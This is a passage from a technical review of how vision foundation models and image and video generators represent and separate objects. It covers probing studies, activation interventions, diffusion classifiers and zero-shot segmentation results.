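The linear probe recovered almost no binding information from the summary token, but more powerful probes recovered just under half. A probe that learned which patches to weight most recovered nearly all of it from the full set of patch vectors.

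Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, found an even larger difference in SigLIP. Their pictures contained one small target among 10 to 50 other objects, and the probe had to identify the target's colour and shape. It had to be right about both the original picture and an edited copy in which the target had swapped features with another object. From the summary vector, the probe succeeded on 3.2% of these pairs, barely above the 2.8% expected by chance. Averaging all the patch vectors gave 3.5%, because it diluted the target's few patches among 729. A probe that learned which part of the picture to focus on reached 93.5%. So failing to find binding in a summary doesn't show that the patches lack it.

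The high scores for patch vectors are less impressive than they look. Huang and colleagues prove that processing a picture can't add binding information, so any that a probe finds was already in the raw pixels. A high score shows that the network has preserved this information in a form that a simple probe can use. Position also accounts for much of the high scores on these pictures. Michalkiewicz and colleagues' target was only about as wide as one patch, so its colour and shape could appear together in one or a few vectors.

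Michalkiewicz and colleagues tested probes on real photographs by asking for the colours of two objects of the same category, such as the upper and the lower animal. A probe that could use the question to choose image patches got both colours right in 17.0% of cases, compared with about 4% for a probe that used pooled vectors. Giving the patch-choosing probe each object's location raised its accuracy to only 33.0%. Noisy labels and objects with several colours account for some of the errors.

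### How far does binding reach?

Two patches picked at random from one object are usually close together, so a probe can score well on IsSameObject while often failing on distant pairs. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, tested this by measuring how the probe's answers change with the distance d between two patches of the same object, while comparing only objects of similar size. The probability that the probe assigned to "same object" fell with distance and then levelled off, roughly following

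P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

The length λ sets how quickly the probability falls, and c is the value at which it levels off. In one test with DINOv3, the probability fell from 0.69 for the closest patches to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart. In that test, λ was about 5.5 patches and c was about 0.43. Singal calls this limited range the spatial horizon of binding. The decay appeared in two collections of photographs, with three kinds of probe, and in CLIP as well as the DINO models. As a result, the probe recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs in objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% in objects of 64 or more.

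The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points less likely to tell apart patches on different objects when both objects belonged to the same category. Matching the pairs for distance or object size barely changed this gap. A classifier that used only the similarity of the vectors had a gap of about 5 or 6 points, so general resemblance doesn't fully explain it. Singal interprets the floor c as a sign of category. On this reading, the probe groups distant patches of a horse partly because both look like horse, which would also lead it to include a second horse nearby.

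If so, 90% accuracy on IsSameObject doesn't mean that the network attaches a single label to all of an object's patches. Much of the score could come from local similarity and category. But the decay is weaker evidence against object representations than it seems. Neighbouring patches have similar features in any picture, so Singal expected some decay. The probe may also have learned part of it during training, because same-object pairs tend to be closer together than different-object pairs, and Singal balanced the number of each kind but not their distances.

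Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, did match the distances. They showed 72 students photographs with two dots and asked whether the dots were on the same object. The students were right 90% of the time. They took longer when dots on the same object were further apart, and they found the task harder when several objects of the same category were present. A probe on DINOv3's final layer, trained on about 30,000 similar examples, was right on 91.9% of test pairs. People have these weaknesses too, so, as with illusory conjunctions, the weaknesses don't show that a network lacks object representations.

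The effect of occlusion depends on what is measured. Singal found that partly hidden objects were no harder to group after accounting for their size. But in Huang and colleagues' computer-rendered scenes, raising the camera so that objects hid less of one another increased the conditioned binding information from 45.0% to 58.7%. They measured this using the summary token and an average of the patch vectors, which may be more sensitive to crowding than the separate patches.

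### Following an outline

One cue the networks might use to group patches is continuity, the principle from Gestalt psychology that parts forming a smooth line or outline probably belong to one thing. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, tested this with pictures of two identical blobs placed close together, so that colour and shape couldn't distinguish them. In control pictures, they broke up the outlines by rotating the patches or shuffling them within each blob.

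Across seven vision transformers, the best IsSameObject accuracy was 90.4% to 99.0% on intact blobs and 6 to 12 percentage points lower on scrambled ones. Continuity therefore helps, but the networks can do most of the grouping without it. They probably used proximity and other cues to reach 81% or more on scrambled blobs, where guessing would score about 50%.

Tartaglini and Lepori traced part of the effect to particular attention heads, the parallel attention operations within a layer. Some heads, mostly in the first four layers, attended more strongly between neighbouring patches when an outline continued from one to the next. To test whether these heads matter, they replaced the outputs of the five most sensitive ones with their average values. In each model, they found a layer where this reduced accuracy more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. The effect was often more selective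 than disabling random heads. They call this result somewhat preliminary, but it identifies a specific operation that contributes to grouping.

### Does learning to reconstruct pictures produce binding?

Li and colleagues found much weaker binding in the MAE than in other networks. This result matters for generators because they, like the MAE, learn by restoring damaged images. However, the MAE did much better in some later tests. The table gives the percentage of pairs classified correctly.

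| Network | Li and colleagues: photographs | Adeli and colleagues: two dots | Tartaglini and Lepori: blobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 98.7 |
| Supervised | 84.2 | 72.2 | 95.5 |
| CLIP | 82.9 | not tested | 91.3 |
| MAE | 76.3 | 80.7 | 99.0 |
| Simple guessing | 72.6 | 50.0 | 50.1 |

In Li and colleagues' test, the MAE scored only 3.7 points above the guessing baseline and fell below a second baseline, a simple threshold on vector distance. Singal also found almost no signal in the MAE, which scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. CLIP scored 0.85. But the MAE did better than the supervised transformers on Adeli and colleagues' photographs, and better than every other network on the blobs.

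The result on the blobs is easy to explain, since they have plain colours and clear outlines, and separating them requires no knowledge of what things are. The disagreement on photographs is harder to explain, but may come from the probes. Li and colleagues and Singal used a quadratic probe, which multiplies the two patch vectors. Adeli and colleagues gave both vectors to a small neural network, which can find other kinds of relation, and used only pictures with two overlapping objects. So the MAE probably holds information about which patches belong together, but in a form that the quadratic probe can't easily recover.

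*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) suggests why reconstruction might produce such features. A network reduces its reconstruction error fastest by learning the patterns that account for most of the variation in pixels. The patterns most useful for recognition account for little of that variation, so the network learns them last. The paper also finds that the type of noise used in training strongly affects which features a network learns. A diffusion model learns to remove many levels of noise rather than to fill in hidden patches, so it may not share the MAE's weakness. In Greff and colleagues' small networks, better noise removal was correlated with better grouping.

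Changing the training goal can also improve grouping. Adeli and colleagues trained supervised networks further to make the similarities between image patches match those in DINOv3. This raised accuracy on the two-dot task by about 8 to 18 points.

### From recognising to generating

Some generators use these recognition networks directly. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) describes diffusion models whose latents are features from a frozen DINO, SigLIP or MAE network. For these models, the tests above measure what the latent of a real photograph contains, but not whether the denoiser can produce new latents in which each object's features are equally consistent.

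Other generators use a recognition network only during training, when the denoiser learns to imitate its activations. In *What matters for Representation Alignment*, Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025) compared 27 such networks. Image quality correlated much more strongly with measures of the pattern of similarities between patches (about 0.85 to 0.89 in absolute value) than with recognition accuracy (0.26). When they mixed DINOv2's summary token into its patch vectors, recognition improved but the generated pictures got worse. Their main similarity measure is higher when nearby patches are more alike than distant ones, which resembles the local part of Singal's result. But their measure of image quality compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures, and doesn't count merged objects.

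Like the small MOSAIC models, these recognition networks learned to separate objects without slots. If generators share the networks' weaknesses, they should fuse neighbouring objects more often when both belong to the same category, and should have particular trouble keeping distant parts of a large object consistent. The dog with two faces fits the first prediction, but the blended goat and duck show that objects from different categories also merge.

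These predictions are uncertain because a generator has a different task. A recognition network only has to preserve the pairing of colours and shapes already present in a photograph, whereas a generator that starts from noise has to create that pairing while making the picture. We also can't use the tests to predict how often a generator will give one object's colour to another, because that depends partly on how it connects words with places in the image. CLIP can hold binding information about a picture and still fail to match that picture to the right caption. Since all the tests used still pictures, they give no direct evidence about whether a video generator will keep track of an object as it moves.

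## What do the activations inside image generators say about objects?

Researchers have fewer tests of binding for image generators than for recognition networks, but they have more often followed up by intervening on a generator's activations.

A high probe score also means something different for a generator. It draws its picture from its activations, so they must contain information about whatever the picture shows. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) made this point in *GAN Dissection* and asked what form the information took in the network, rather than whether it was present. In a diffusion model, a successful probe is more informative early in denoising, when the latent is still mostly noise, than late, when the latent already contains most of the picture.

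### Categories

Bau and colleagues studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a random vector into a picture in a single pass and were the leading image generators before diffusion models. Their GANs produced scenes such as churches, kitchens and dining rooms. Each layer has hundreds of units, and each unit produces a coarse map of where in the picture it is active. The researchers compared these maps with outlines that a separate network drew around the objects in the finished picture.

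Many units matched a kind of object. One unit in the dining-room GAN was active on tables of different colours, materials and shapes, and 31 of the 512 units in its layer matched tables or parts of tables. Units that matched objects were most common in the middle layers, while units in later layers matched edges, colours and materials.

Bau and colleagues then set the units for trees to zero in the church GAN. This removed trees from the pictures but left the buildings, and switching off more units removed more trees. When they forced the same units on at another location, a tree that suited its surroundings appeared there. The GAN therefore used information about a category and its region. But the researchers measured the area that trees covered, which can be the same for one large tree and three small ones, so the experiment doesn't test whether the GAN represents individual trees.

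Diffusion models also have activations for categories. *Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2024) studied Stable Diffusion 1.5 with sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a network's activations from a small number of active features, many of which correspond to something recognisable. At the narrowest layer of the U-Net, the features responded to pictures with animals in similar positions. In a later layer, many responded to particular breeds of cat or dog. A classifier using this later layer identified the breed correctly 88.6% of the time, compared with 70.0% using the narrowest layer. In a still later layer, many features responded to textures such as grass.

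These features can show only category, because Kim and colleagues discarded the information about where each animal was by averaging each layer's activations over the whole picture before training the autoencoder. They also didn't intervene on the features.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, did intervene on similar features in FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion transformer that makes a picture in four steps. Between its attention operations, a small network processes each vector separately. For many of these networks, they trained a substitute that produces nearly the same output from a few active features. In the part of FLUX they studied, the prompt's words and the picture's patches have separate features and exchange information through attention.

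Strongly reversing FLUX's word features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, while doing so during the last two steps removed it from none of 36. FLUX therefore uses these features to determine what to draw, but only early on.

### Object and background

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, tested whether an early version of Stable Diffusion represents where the main object is. They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 steps each and kept 617, discarding the rest mainly because they were corrupted or unsuitable. One existing program marked the most eye-catching object or objects in each finished picture, and another estimated the depth at each point. The researchers trained linear probes to predict these labels from the activations of the self-attention layers, with separate probes for each layer and step. They used 246 pictures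 for training and the other 371 for testing.

They measured the match between the predicted region A and the labelled region B with the Dice coefficient:

D = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The overlap score is 1 if the regions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. At the last denoising step, probes on layers in the second half of Stable Diffusion's network averaged 0.85. The best probe on a copy of the network with random weights reached 0.30. Probes also predicted depth with about half the error of the best probe on the random copy, even though Stable Diffusion's training had included no depth measurements.

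The probes could outline the object as early as the second step, and their average score reached 0.84 by the fifth. The program that supplied the labels couldn't find objects in the noisy pictures from these early steps. A probe on the autoencoder that converts latents into pictures scored only 0.15 at the fifth step, so the denoiser wasn't just passing on an outline that was already easy to read from the latent.

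To test whether the model uses this information, Chen and colleagues moved the object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction, in pictures 512 pixels wide. During the first five steps, they adjusted the activations until the probe predicted the moved outline, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. The object in the new picture overlapped the target outline with a median Dice coefficient of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the object in the original picture. This is good evidence that the model uses the representation, because general damage to the activations would be unlikely to move an object towards a chosen position.

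The result shows only that the model distinguishes an object from its background, which is easier than distinguishing objects from each other. The probes predicted a single foreground region, which would cover both dogs if two stood side by side. In a few examples made by hand, Chen and colleagues copied an object's pattern in the model's depth representation to another part of the scene, and a second object appeared there. This doesn't show that the model represents each object separately.

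### Instances of the same kind

Binyamin, Tewel and colleagues (2024), in *Make It Count*, looked for activations in Stable Diffusion XL that separate objects of the same kind. They compared self-attention features from many layers and noise levels using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the features vary most, and displayed these directions as colours. In most layers, different instances didn't have clearly different colours, but in one layer in the second half of the network, each instance had its own. This separation became clear about halfway through the noise levels. Earlier, some of the eggs in one picture still shared a colour.

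Binyamin and colleagues turned these features into countable objects in three steps:

1. They used cross-attention from a word such as "cats" to find the patches that belong to any cat.
2. They grouped these patches by the similarity of their self-attention features, using a clustering method that doesn't need the number of groups in advance.
3. They counted each group as one object.

In one example, the prompt asked for six cats but Stable Diffusion XL was drawing four, and the method found four groups. So a model can draw the wrong number of objects while still separating the ones it draws.

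These features are the most direct evidence that an image generator represents individual objects, but Binyamin and colleagues show the separation in pictures and don't report how often the groups match the real objects. Position might also explain much of the separation, as with Li and colleagues' four identical cars. A stricter test would use identical animals that touch.

It is also unclear whether the model uses the features. Binyamin and colleagues used the groups to correct the number of objects, which raised accuracy from 26% to 54% according to human raters. But they did so by planning a new layout and regenerating the picture with attention directed to fit it, without editing the instance features themselves. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, an older model settled the main object's position within the first few steps. If Stable Diffusion XL does the same, features that become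 clear only halfway through may result from the layout rather than help create it.

### Colours and positions

Mazur and colleagues offer some evidence about binding from circuit tracing, a method that calculates how much each earlier feature contributes to a chosen later one. To make the contributions add up, they held the attention weights fixed at the values FLUX used for the prompt.

FLUX has features that respond to red patches on any object. The same feature can represent an apple's red and a car's red, but it can link the colour to the apple by being active on the apple's patches.

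For a prompt with a red house on the left and a blue car on the right, a word feature for "left" contributed to the image feature for red. With the positions swapped, a word feature for "right" contributed instead. Both prompts contained the same words, so the contributions reflected which words belonged together.

Mazur and colleagues tested this by amplifying the "right" feature and reversing the "left" feature, which put the red object in the right half of the picture 85% of the time. But in the example they show, the blue car stayed on the right too. The intervention confirms that FLUX uses these features to place objects, but not that changing them can move one object separately. The features respond to "left" and "right" whichever object the words describe, so something else must match each word to the correct object. Attention is the obvious candidate, but the method holds attention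 fixed and, as Mazur and colleagues acknowledge, can't explain why the model attends where it does.

They also looked for the origin of colour errors. For "a red apple and a blue cup", the blue image feature received contributions from word features for "red" that were 10 to 100 times weaker than the main ones. When they multiplied the activations of such features by 30 in a set of similar prompts, the blue object turned red in 25% of pictures and the surroundings turned red in 62.5%. This shows that amplifying features for the wrong colour word can change an object's colour, but not that the weak contributions cause the errors that occur without intervention.

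Other colour errors come from what the model has learned about a category. FLUX often draws "a white stop sign" as red because features on the words "stop sign" activate the red image feature more strongly than "white" inhibits it. Across eight prompts with unusual colours, FLUX produced the requested colour 36.2% of the time. Reversing the red feature and three features that contribute to it raised this to 82.1%, but also destroyed the object in 13.8% of pictures. A wrong colour therefore isn't always a binding error, since FLUX can draw a red stop sign even when nothing else in the prompt is red.

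### Numbers

A model might represent roughly how many apples a picture contains without representing each apple, for example through the total area they cover. Mazur and colleagues found an image feature in FLUX that was about five times as active for five apples as for one, but about equally active for three and five. The feature therefore distinguishes one object from several but doesn't track how many there are.

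The word features differed more between the prompts. With "one", FLUX activated features for "one" and "single". With "three", it activated mainly "three" and, more weakly, "two" and "several". With "five", the active features included every number from two to eight, as well as "several". Mazur and colleagues suggest that this mixture may be a source of counting errors.

Mazur and colleagues then amplified the features for different numbers in prompts that asked for five objects, and one person counted the objects in the images. FLUX drew 5.31 objects on average without amplification. Amplifying "three" lowered the average to 4.33, while "four" gave 5.49, "five" gave 6.44 and "seven" gave 8.05. Amplifying larger numbers produced more objects, which confirms that the model uses these features. But amplifying "five" moved the average further from five. They conclude that FLUX represents the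 order of the numbers better than their exact values. The overshoot may also be a side effect of multiplying the activations by 30, which probably takes them far beyond their normal range.

In *CountSteer*, Boo, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal that a picture has the wrong number of objects. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate pictures from prompts that asked for one to four objects, such as "three cats", and picked out by hand 200 with the right number and 200 with the wrong number. The vectors that image patches use to draw information from the prompt differed between the two groups. Boo and colleagues conclude that the model is "implicitly aware" of its own counting accuracy.

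The activations could differ between correct and incorrect pictures even if the model never compares the picture with the prompt, because pictures with the wrong number of objects also differ in layout. Stable Diffusion also makes more mistakes with larger numbers, so the signal could partly reflect the number in the prompt unless the correct and incorrect pictures had the same mix of requested numbers. Boo and colleagues don't report whether they did.

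Boo and colleagues also moved the activations towards the average for correct pictures during the first 10 of 50 steps. Accuracy rose from 50% to 54% on 100 test pictures. A difference of four pictures could easily be due to chance, so this is weak evidence that the model uses the signal. Even if it does, the signal describes the whole picture and doesn't identify any one object.

### The missing same-object test

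*A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* (Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) is the closest diffusion-model study to Li and colleagues' same-object test. It used photographs in which something in front of an object splits it into separate visible parts, such as two pieces of one sofa. A probe was used to predict whether two marked regions belonged to the same object.

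Zhan and colleagues added noise to each photograph, ran Stable Diffusion's denoiser on it and averaged the activations over each of two regions. They gave a linear classifier the absolute difference between the two averages, so it could compare the regions directly, which the linear IsSameObject probe could not do.

On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 84.8 for Stable Diffusion, about the same as the 84.4 for DINOv2, one of the best recognition networks. But the classifier might have relied on the objects' categories. In the example that Zhan and colleagues show, the wrong match for the piece of sofa is a monitor, and they describe no separate test with two objects of the same kind. The classifier also didn't have to find boundaries, because people had already outlined the regions. Without an intervention, the result doesn't show that Stable Diffusion uses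 the information when it generates images.

No published study appears to have probed individual patches of a diffusion model for whether they belong to the same object, or to have measured binding information in one as Huang and colleagues did for DINOv2. Researchers have fine-tuned generators to outline objects, but fine-tuning changes the network, so the results don't directly measure the original activations. Testing for object persistence requires probing video models.

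A convincing probe would use touching animals of the same breed and compare pairs of patches that are equally far apart, because Singal found that both distance and category affect such probes on recognition networks. It would also need to outperform probes on an untrained denoiser and on the noisy latent itself, preferably at early steps. Researchers could then change the features that separate the two animals. If giving two dogs the same instance features made them fuse, while an equally large change to other features didn't, that would show the generator uses these features to keep the dogs apart.

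## Can generators pick out the objects in a picture they are shown?

Researchers can also test a generator without a probe by giving it a finished picture and checking whether its output separates the objects. Success shows that the model can use information about the objects as well as hold it, because the answer comes from the generator rather than a separate classifier.

### Matching captions to pictures

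A denoiser trains on noisy pictures with captions, so a caption that fits a picture should help it remove the noise. Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, used this to turn generators into classifiers. They added noise to a picture, ran the denoiser with each candidate caption and measured the error. After repeating this at many noise levels, they chose the caption c with the lowest average error:

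E(c) = average over t and ε of w_t · ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

The symbols mean the same as in the training objective, and w_t is the weight given to each noise level. Clark and Jaini measured the error in the predicted clean picture, which only changes the weights. Every caption is paired with the same noisy pictures, so any difference in error comes from the caption. The generator needs no further training.

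The binding test uses computer-rendered pictures of two objects with different shapes. In the pair tasks, both captions mention the same features, such as "a small sphere and a large cube" and "a large sphere and a small cube". A model that detects only which features are present can do no better than guess. In the single-object tasks, each caption describes one object. For a picture of a yellow sphere and a gray cube, for example, one caption might describe a yellow sphere and the other a gray sphere. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Imagen (an early Google generator), Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CLIP. Guessing would score 50%.

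| Task | Imagen | Stable Diffusion | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this colour present? | 96 | 85 | 94 |
| Is this shape present? | 85 | 91 | 91 |
| Pair: shape and colour | 100 | 85 | 54 |
| Pair: shape and size | 99 | 63 | 52 |
| Pair: colour and size | 86 | 59 | 48 |
| Pair: shape and position | 74 | 49 | 50 |
| Pair: colour and position | 72 | 53 | 49 |
| Pair: size and position | 69 | 54 | 51 |
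| Single object: colour of a given shape | 73 | 59 | 53 |
| Single object: shape of a given colour | 66 | 65 | 52 |

CLIP recognised the colours and shapes but couldn't match them to each other. Imagen did better than chance on every pair task, while Stable Diffusion could bind shape to colour but couldn't use position. Both generators date from 2022, so these scores are mainly of historical interest, but they show that even early diffusion models could use some binding information.

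Imagen did much worse when the caption described only one object, and was near chance whenever size or position was involved. It often chose the caption with the larger object's colour, such as "a gray sphere" for a picture with a large gray cube and a small yellow sphere. Clark and Jaini suggest that at high noise levels, naming the colour of a large region helps the denoiser even if the caption attaches it to the wrong shape. If so, a wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model has confused the two objects, because the error is summed over the whole picture and a lower error on the cube can outweigh a higher error on the sphere.

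The test results also depend on the text encoder. Imagen uses T5, a language model, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's text encoder, and Clark and Jaini think this may explain part of Imagen's advantage. A generator could represent two objects in the picture separately and still fail the test because its text encoder did not preserve which adjective went with which noun.

### When the caption test fails

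*Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a larger scale, using Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and 3 Medium on 33 tasks from ten benchmarks. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium did better than CLIP on positions, but CLIP usually did better at recognising objects and counting. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was the best of the three generators at drawing scenes with several objects, yet its average accuracy was 39%, compared with 43% for the older versions.

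One explanation is that the benchmark pictures were unlike those it generates. To test this, Jeong and colleagues generated pictures from GenEval prompts with each model and kept those that three people judged correct. Each model, used as a classifier, then had to pick the original prompt from a set of alternatives, such as the same two objects with "right of" in place of "left of". On their own pictures, models that were better at drawing a type of scene were also better at recognising it (a correlation of 0.77). But Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's accuracy was up to 40 percentage points lower on pictures by the other two models than on its own.

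The results on the models' own pictures need some caution, because the selection kept only scenes the model could already draw. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, only 6 of 400 pictures had the objects in the right positions.

The choice of noise levels mattered too. With very little noise, the caption hardly affects what the denoiser does. With too much, the model replaces the picture with a new one that fits the caption. Only a range in between is useful, and for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium it was narrow. Jeong and colleagues used 5% of the examples in each task to learn how much weight to give each noise level, and another 5% to check the choice. The model's accuracy on a colour-and-shape binding task rose from 63% to 98%. A few weights on noise levels can't determine which colour belongs to which shape, so the denoiser must already have been sensitive to the pairing. The score had been lower because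 the classifier averaged in uninformative noise levels.

### Asking a video generator to colour in the objects

Unlike choosing the right caption, segmentation requires a model to show where each object ends by marking which pixels belong to it. In instance segmentation, two dogs must get separate outlines, or masks.

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, tried this with Veo 3, a Google video generator, without any fine-tuning. They supplied a photograph as the first frame and asked for an animation in which the background fades away and a different flat colour covers each distinct thing. The prompt didn't say what the things were or how many there were. Software then sorted the pixels by hue and compared each coloured region A with the correct outline B, using intersection over union:

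IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is stricter than the Dice coefficient: an IoU of 60% corresponds to a Dice coefficient of 75%.

Veo 3 reached an average IoU of 74%, about the same as the 73% for the image generator Nano Banana. Veo 3's score fell to 66% when the background was white instead of green. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that green screens may be common in its training videos. Those videos may also include demonstrations of segmentation software, so the task may not have been entirely new to the model.

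The test was easy in several ways. It used 50 photographs with one to three large objects each. The score of 74% comes from the best frame in ten videos per photograph, which can't be identified without knowing the right answer. Each real object was scored against its best-matching coloured region, with no penalty for extra regions.

In a second test, Veo 3 had to move the animals in a picture into a row on a white background. Each picture contained one to nine animals that didn't overlap. For up to 93% of the pictures, Veo 3 produced the right number of animals at least once in ten attempts. Ten random guesses between one and nine would include the right number 69% of the time. These results show that a video generator can separate a few well-spaced objects on request, but they are little evidence of how it handles crowded scenes or touching animals.

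### Vision Banana

Prompting alone doesn't reliably get generators to produce pictures that software can convert into masks. To address this, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, created Vision Banana by training Nano Banana Pro further on its original data mixed with a small share of vision tasks.

For instance segmentation, the prompt names one kind of object and a background colour, and asks for each instance in a different colour. Because nobody knows the number of instances beforehand, the model chooses the colours. A separate program turns the coloured picture into masks:

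1. It removes pixels close to the background colour.
2. It groups neighbouring pixels of nearly the same colour.
3. It discards tiny groups and thin halos along boundaries.
4. It joins separated groups of the same colour if they are close enough, since something in front may have split one object in two.

The fourth step means that Vision Banana can mark two visible pieces as one object by giving them the same colour.

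The main test was SA-Co/Gold, which pairs pictures with short descriptions of things that may or may not be present. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, first decided whether the thing was there, and Vision Banana drew masks only if Gemini decided it was. In the table, presence measures how well a system makes that first decision, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect. Mask quality combines how many objects the masks find and how many of the masks are correct, at ten levels of strictness. The overall score multiplies presence by mask quality within each part of the benchmark and then averages the results. OWLv2 and DINO-X are specialised detection systems. SAM 3 belongs to the Segment Anything family of networks, which were built for segmentation and trained on very large numbers of masks.

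| System | Overall | Presence | Mask quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 54.1 | 0.82 | 66.1 |
| Vision Banana with Gemini | 47.5 | 0.84 | 56.0 |
| OWLv2 | 24.6 | 0.57 | 42.0 |
| DINO-X | 21.3 | 0.38 | 55.2 |

Vision Banana's overall score is more than twice DINO-X's, but its masks are only slightly better, so most of the lead comes from Gemini. SAM 3 had an advantage because, unlike Vision Banana, it trained on data from the same collection. Gabeur and colleagues add that the reference masks came from SAM models, and that Vision Banana's slightly smaller and finer masks lose points at the strictest levels.

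Those explanations probably don't account for the difference in crowded scenes, where Vision Banana's mask quality was 41.2 and SAM 3's was 67.7. Vision Banana coloured 17 separate fingernails and toenails correctly in one picture, but in others it merged several post boxes, pieces of furniture or columns into one object. So it makes merging errors when it analyses pictures too, although some may have happened while it was drawing the coloured masks.

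The extra training hardly changed the model's ability to draw. People preferred Vision Banana's pictures to Nano Banana Pro's 53.5% of the time. Yet Nano Banana Pro blended faces in about a quarter of the pictures in Tian and colleagues' test. Evidently, a model that can outline separate people in a finished photograph may still blend their features when it draws them.

### Did fine-tuning teach the grouping?

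Gabeur and colleagues conclude that Nano Banana Pro already had the representations it needed and that the extra training only taught it the output format. But that training included masks other models had made for web pictures, which presumably covered many kinds of object. Vision Banana could have learned some of its grouping from those masks.

Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash (2025), in *GEN2SEG*, offer a better test of this objection because they used masks only for indoor furnishings and cars. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on about 86,000 computer-rendered pictures with only those objects labelled, then tested it on people, animals and other kinds of object for which it had never received a mask.

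The fine-tuned model takes a clean picture with a blank caption and produces a coloured map in one step. The training rule doesn't specify any object's colour. If p_j is the colour at pixel j and μ_i is the average colour over object i, the rule penalises differences between p_j and μ_i inside the object. Outside it, the penalty grows as the colours become more alike, in proportion to

1 / (1 + ‖p_j − μ_i‖²)

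A similar term pushes the average colours of different objects apart. Software makes a mask by selecting the pixels with colours similar to the one at a chosen point.

Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash compared the result with the original SAM, which was trained on 1.1 billion masks of all kinds of things. They also fine-tuned a masked autoencoder (MAE) and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, on the same narrow set. The table gives the average IoU, in percent, from a single point at the centre of each object. The first three columns cover photographs of kinds of object that were not in the fine-tuning masks.

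| Model | Large objects | Medium | Small | Paintings | Thin structures | Luggage X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 57.0 | 59.5 | 56.9 | 50.2 | 16.8 | 44.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 57.6 | 38.8 | 8.5 | 48.2 | 51.4 | 30.9 |
| MAE, huge | 50.0 | 23.2 | 3.5 | 40.3 | 34.9 | 24.1 |
| MAE, base | 44.6 | 17.8 | 2.9 | 34.3 | 31.1 | 21.6 |
| DINO, base | 35.0 | 11.0 | 1.7 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 14.9 |

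Stable Diffusion matched SAM on large objects and did far better on thin structures such as wires and fences. It failed on most small objects, perhaps partly because it worked at a lower resolution. Even SAM's scores are modest because a single point is ambiguous. A click on a shirt, for example, could mean the shirt or the person wearing it. Turning the pictures grey lowered Stable Diffusion's score on large objects by less than one point, so the model wasn't just grouping pixels of the same colour.

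The grouping didn't require a wide variety of masks. Stable Diffusion still scored 47.6% on large objects when fine-tuned on masks of just books, chairs, lamps, tables and pillows, and 47.1% when fine-tuned on pictures of simple textured shapes. Fine-tuning on ordinary photographs that included the tested categories, such as zebras and people, raised the score only to 64.0%, so the model learned little about those categories from their masks.

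However, fine-tuning on chairs could teach a model general rules that also work for zebras, such as following a closed outline. Yet DINO was fine-tuned on the same masks as MAE and scored almost ten points lower on large objects, even though both had learned from the same photographs and their base versions are about the same size. The fine-tuned DINO found objects but separated them poorly. This suggests that learning to produce pictures contributes something that the masks alone don't.

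The comparison isn't completely fair, because MAE kept the decoder from its original training, while DINO was connected to a new layer and a decoder taken from Stable Diffusion. Training a network from scratch on the same masks would show more directly how much can be learned from the masks alone.

MAE's success is surprising given its weak score in Li and colleagues' same-object test. Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash also froze different parts of the huge MAE during fine-tuning. Training only the decoder gave 53.5% on large objects, slightly better than training everything. Training only the last layer and the final conversion to colours gave 36.4%, and training only the conversion gave 19.6%. The frozen part therefore holds much of what the model needs to separate objects, but in a form that takes at least one more layer to read well. This fits the earlier explanation of that weak score.

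### Finding objects by poking them

A different approach avoids masks by using Spelke's idea that an object is something that moves as a unit. In *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025) trained a model called SpelkeNet on internet videos and other footage. From a still picture, it predicts optical flow, the direction and distance that each part of the picture would move. Unlike a diffusion model, SpelkeNet predicts the flow one small patch at a time, in any order, and each prediction takes the earlier ones into account.

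This makes it possible to ask what would happen if something moved. Venkatesh and colleagues call the method counterfactual probing, and it works as follows:

1. They tell the model that the camera is still, so that any motion must belong to the objects.
2. They choose a point and give it a virtual poke, by adding a motion at that point to the model's input.
3. SpelkeNet fills in the motion of the rest of the picture. They sample this several times, because a poked hand could move alone or with the whole person.
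4. They repeat the process with pokes in other directions and keep the places that consistently move with the poke.

For R pokes, the score of a place u is

s(u) = (1/R) · Σ_r f_r · m_r(u)

Here f_r is the motion of poke r, and m_r(u) is the average motion that the model predicts at u. The dot denotes their dot product, which is large when both motions are large and point the same way. An automatic threshold on s(u) gives the object's outline.

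With an earlier type of model, the counterfactual world model, researchers simulated a poke more crudely, by copying a patch of the picture to a new position and having the model fill in the rest of the next frame. These models produce a single prediction, so when several outcomes were possible, they averaged them into a blurry image, and nearby objects often merged.

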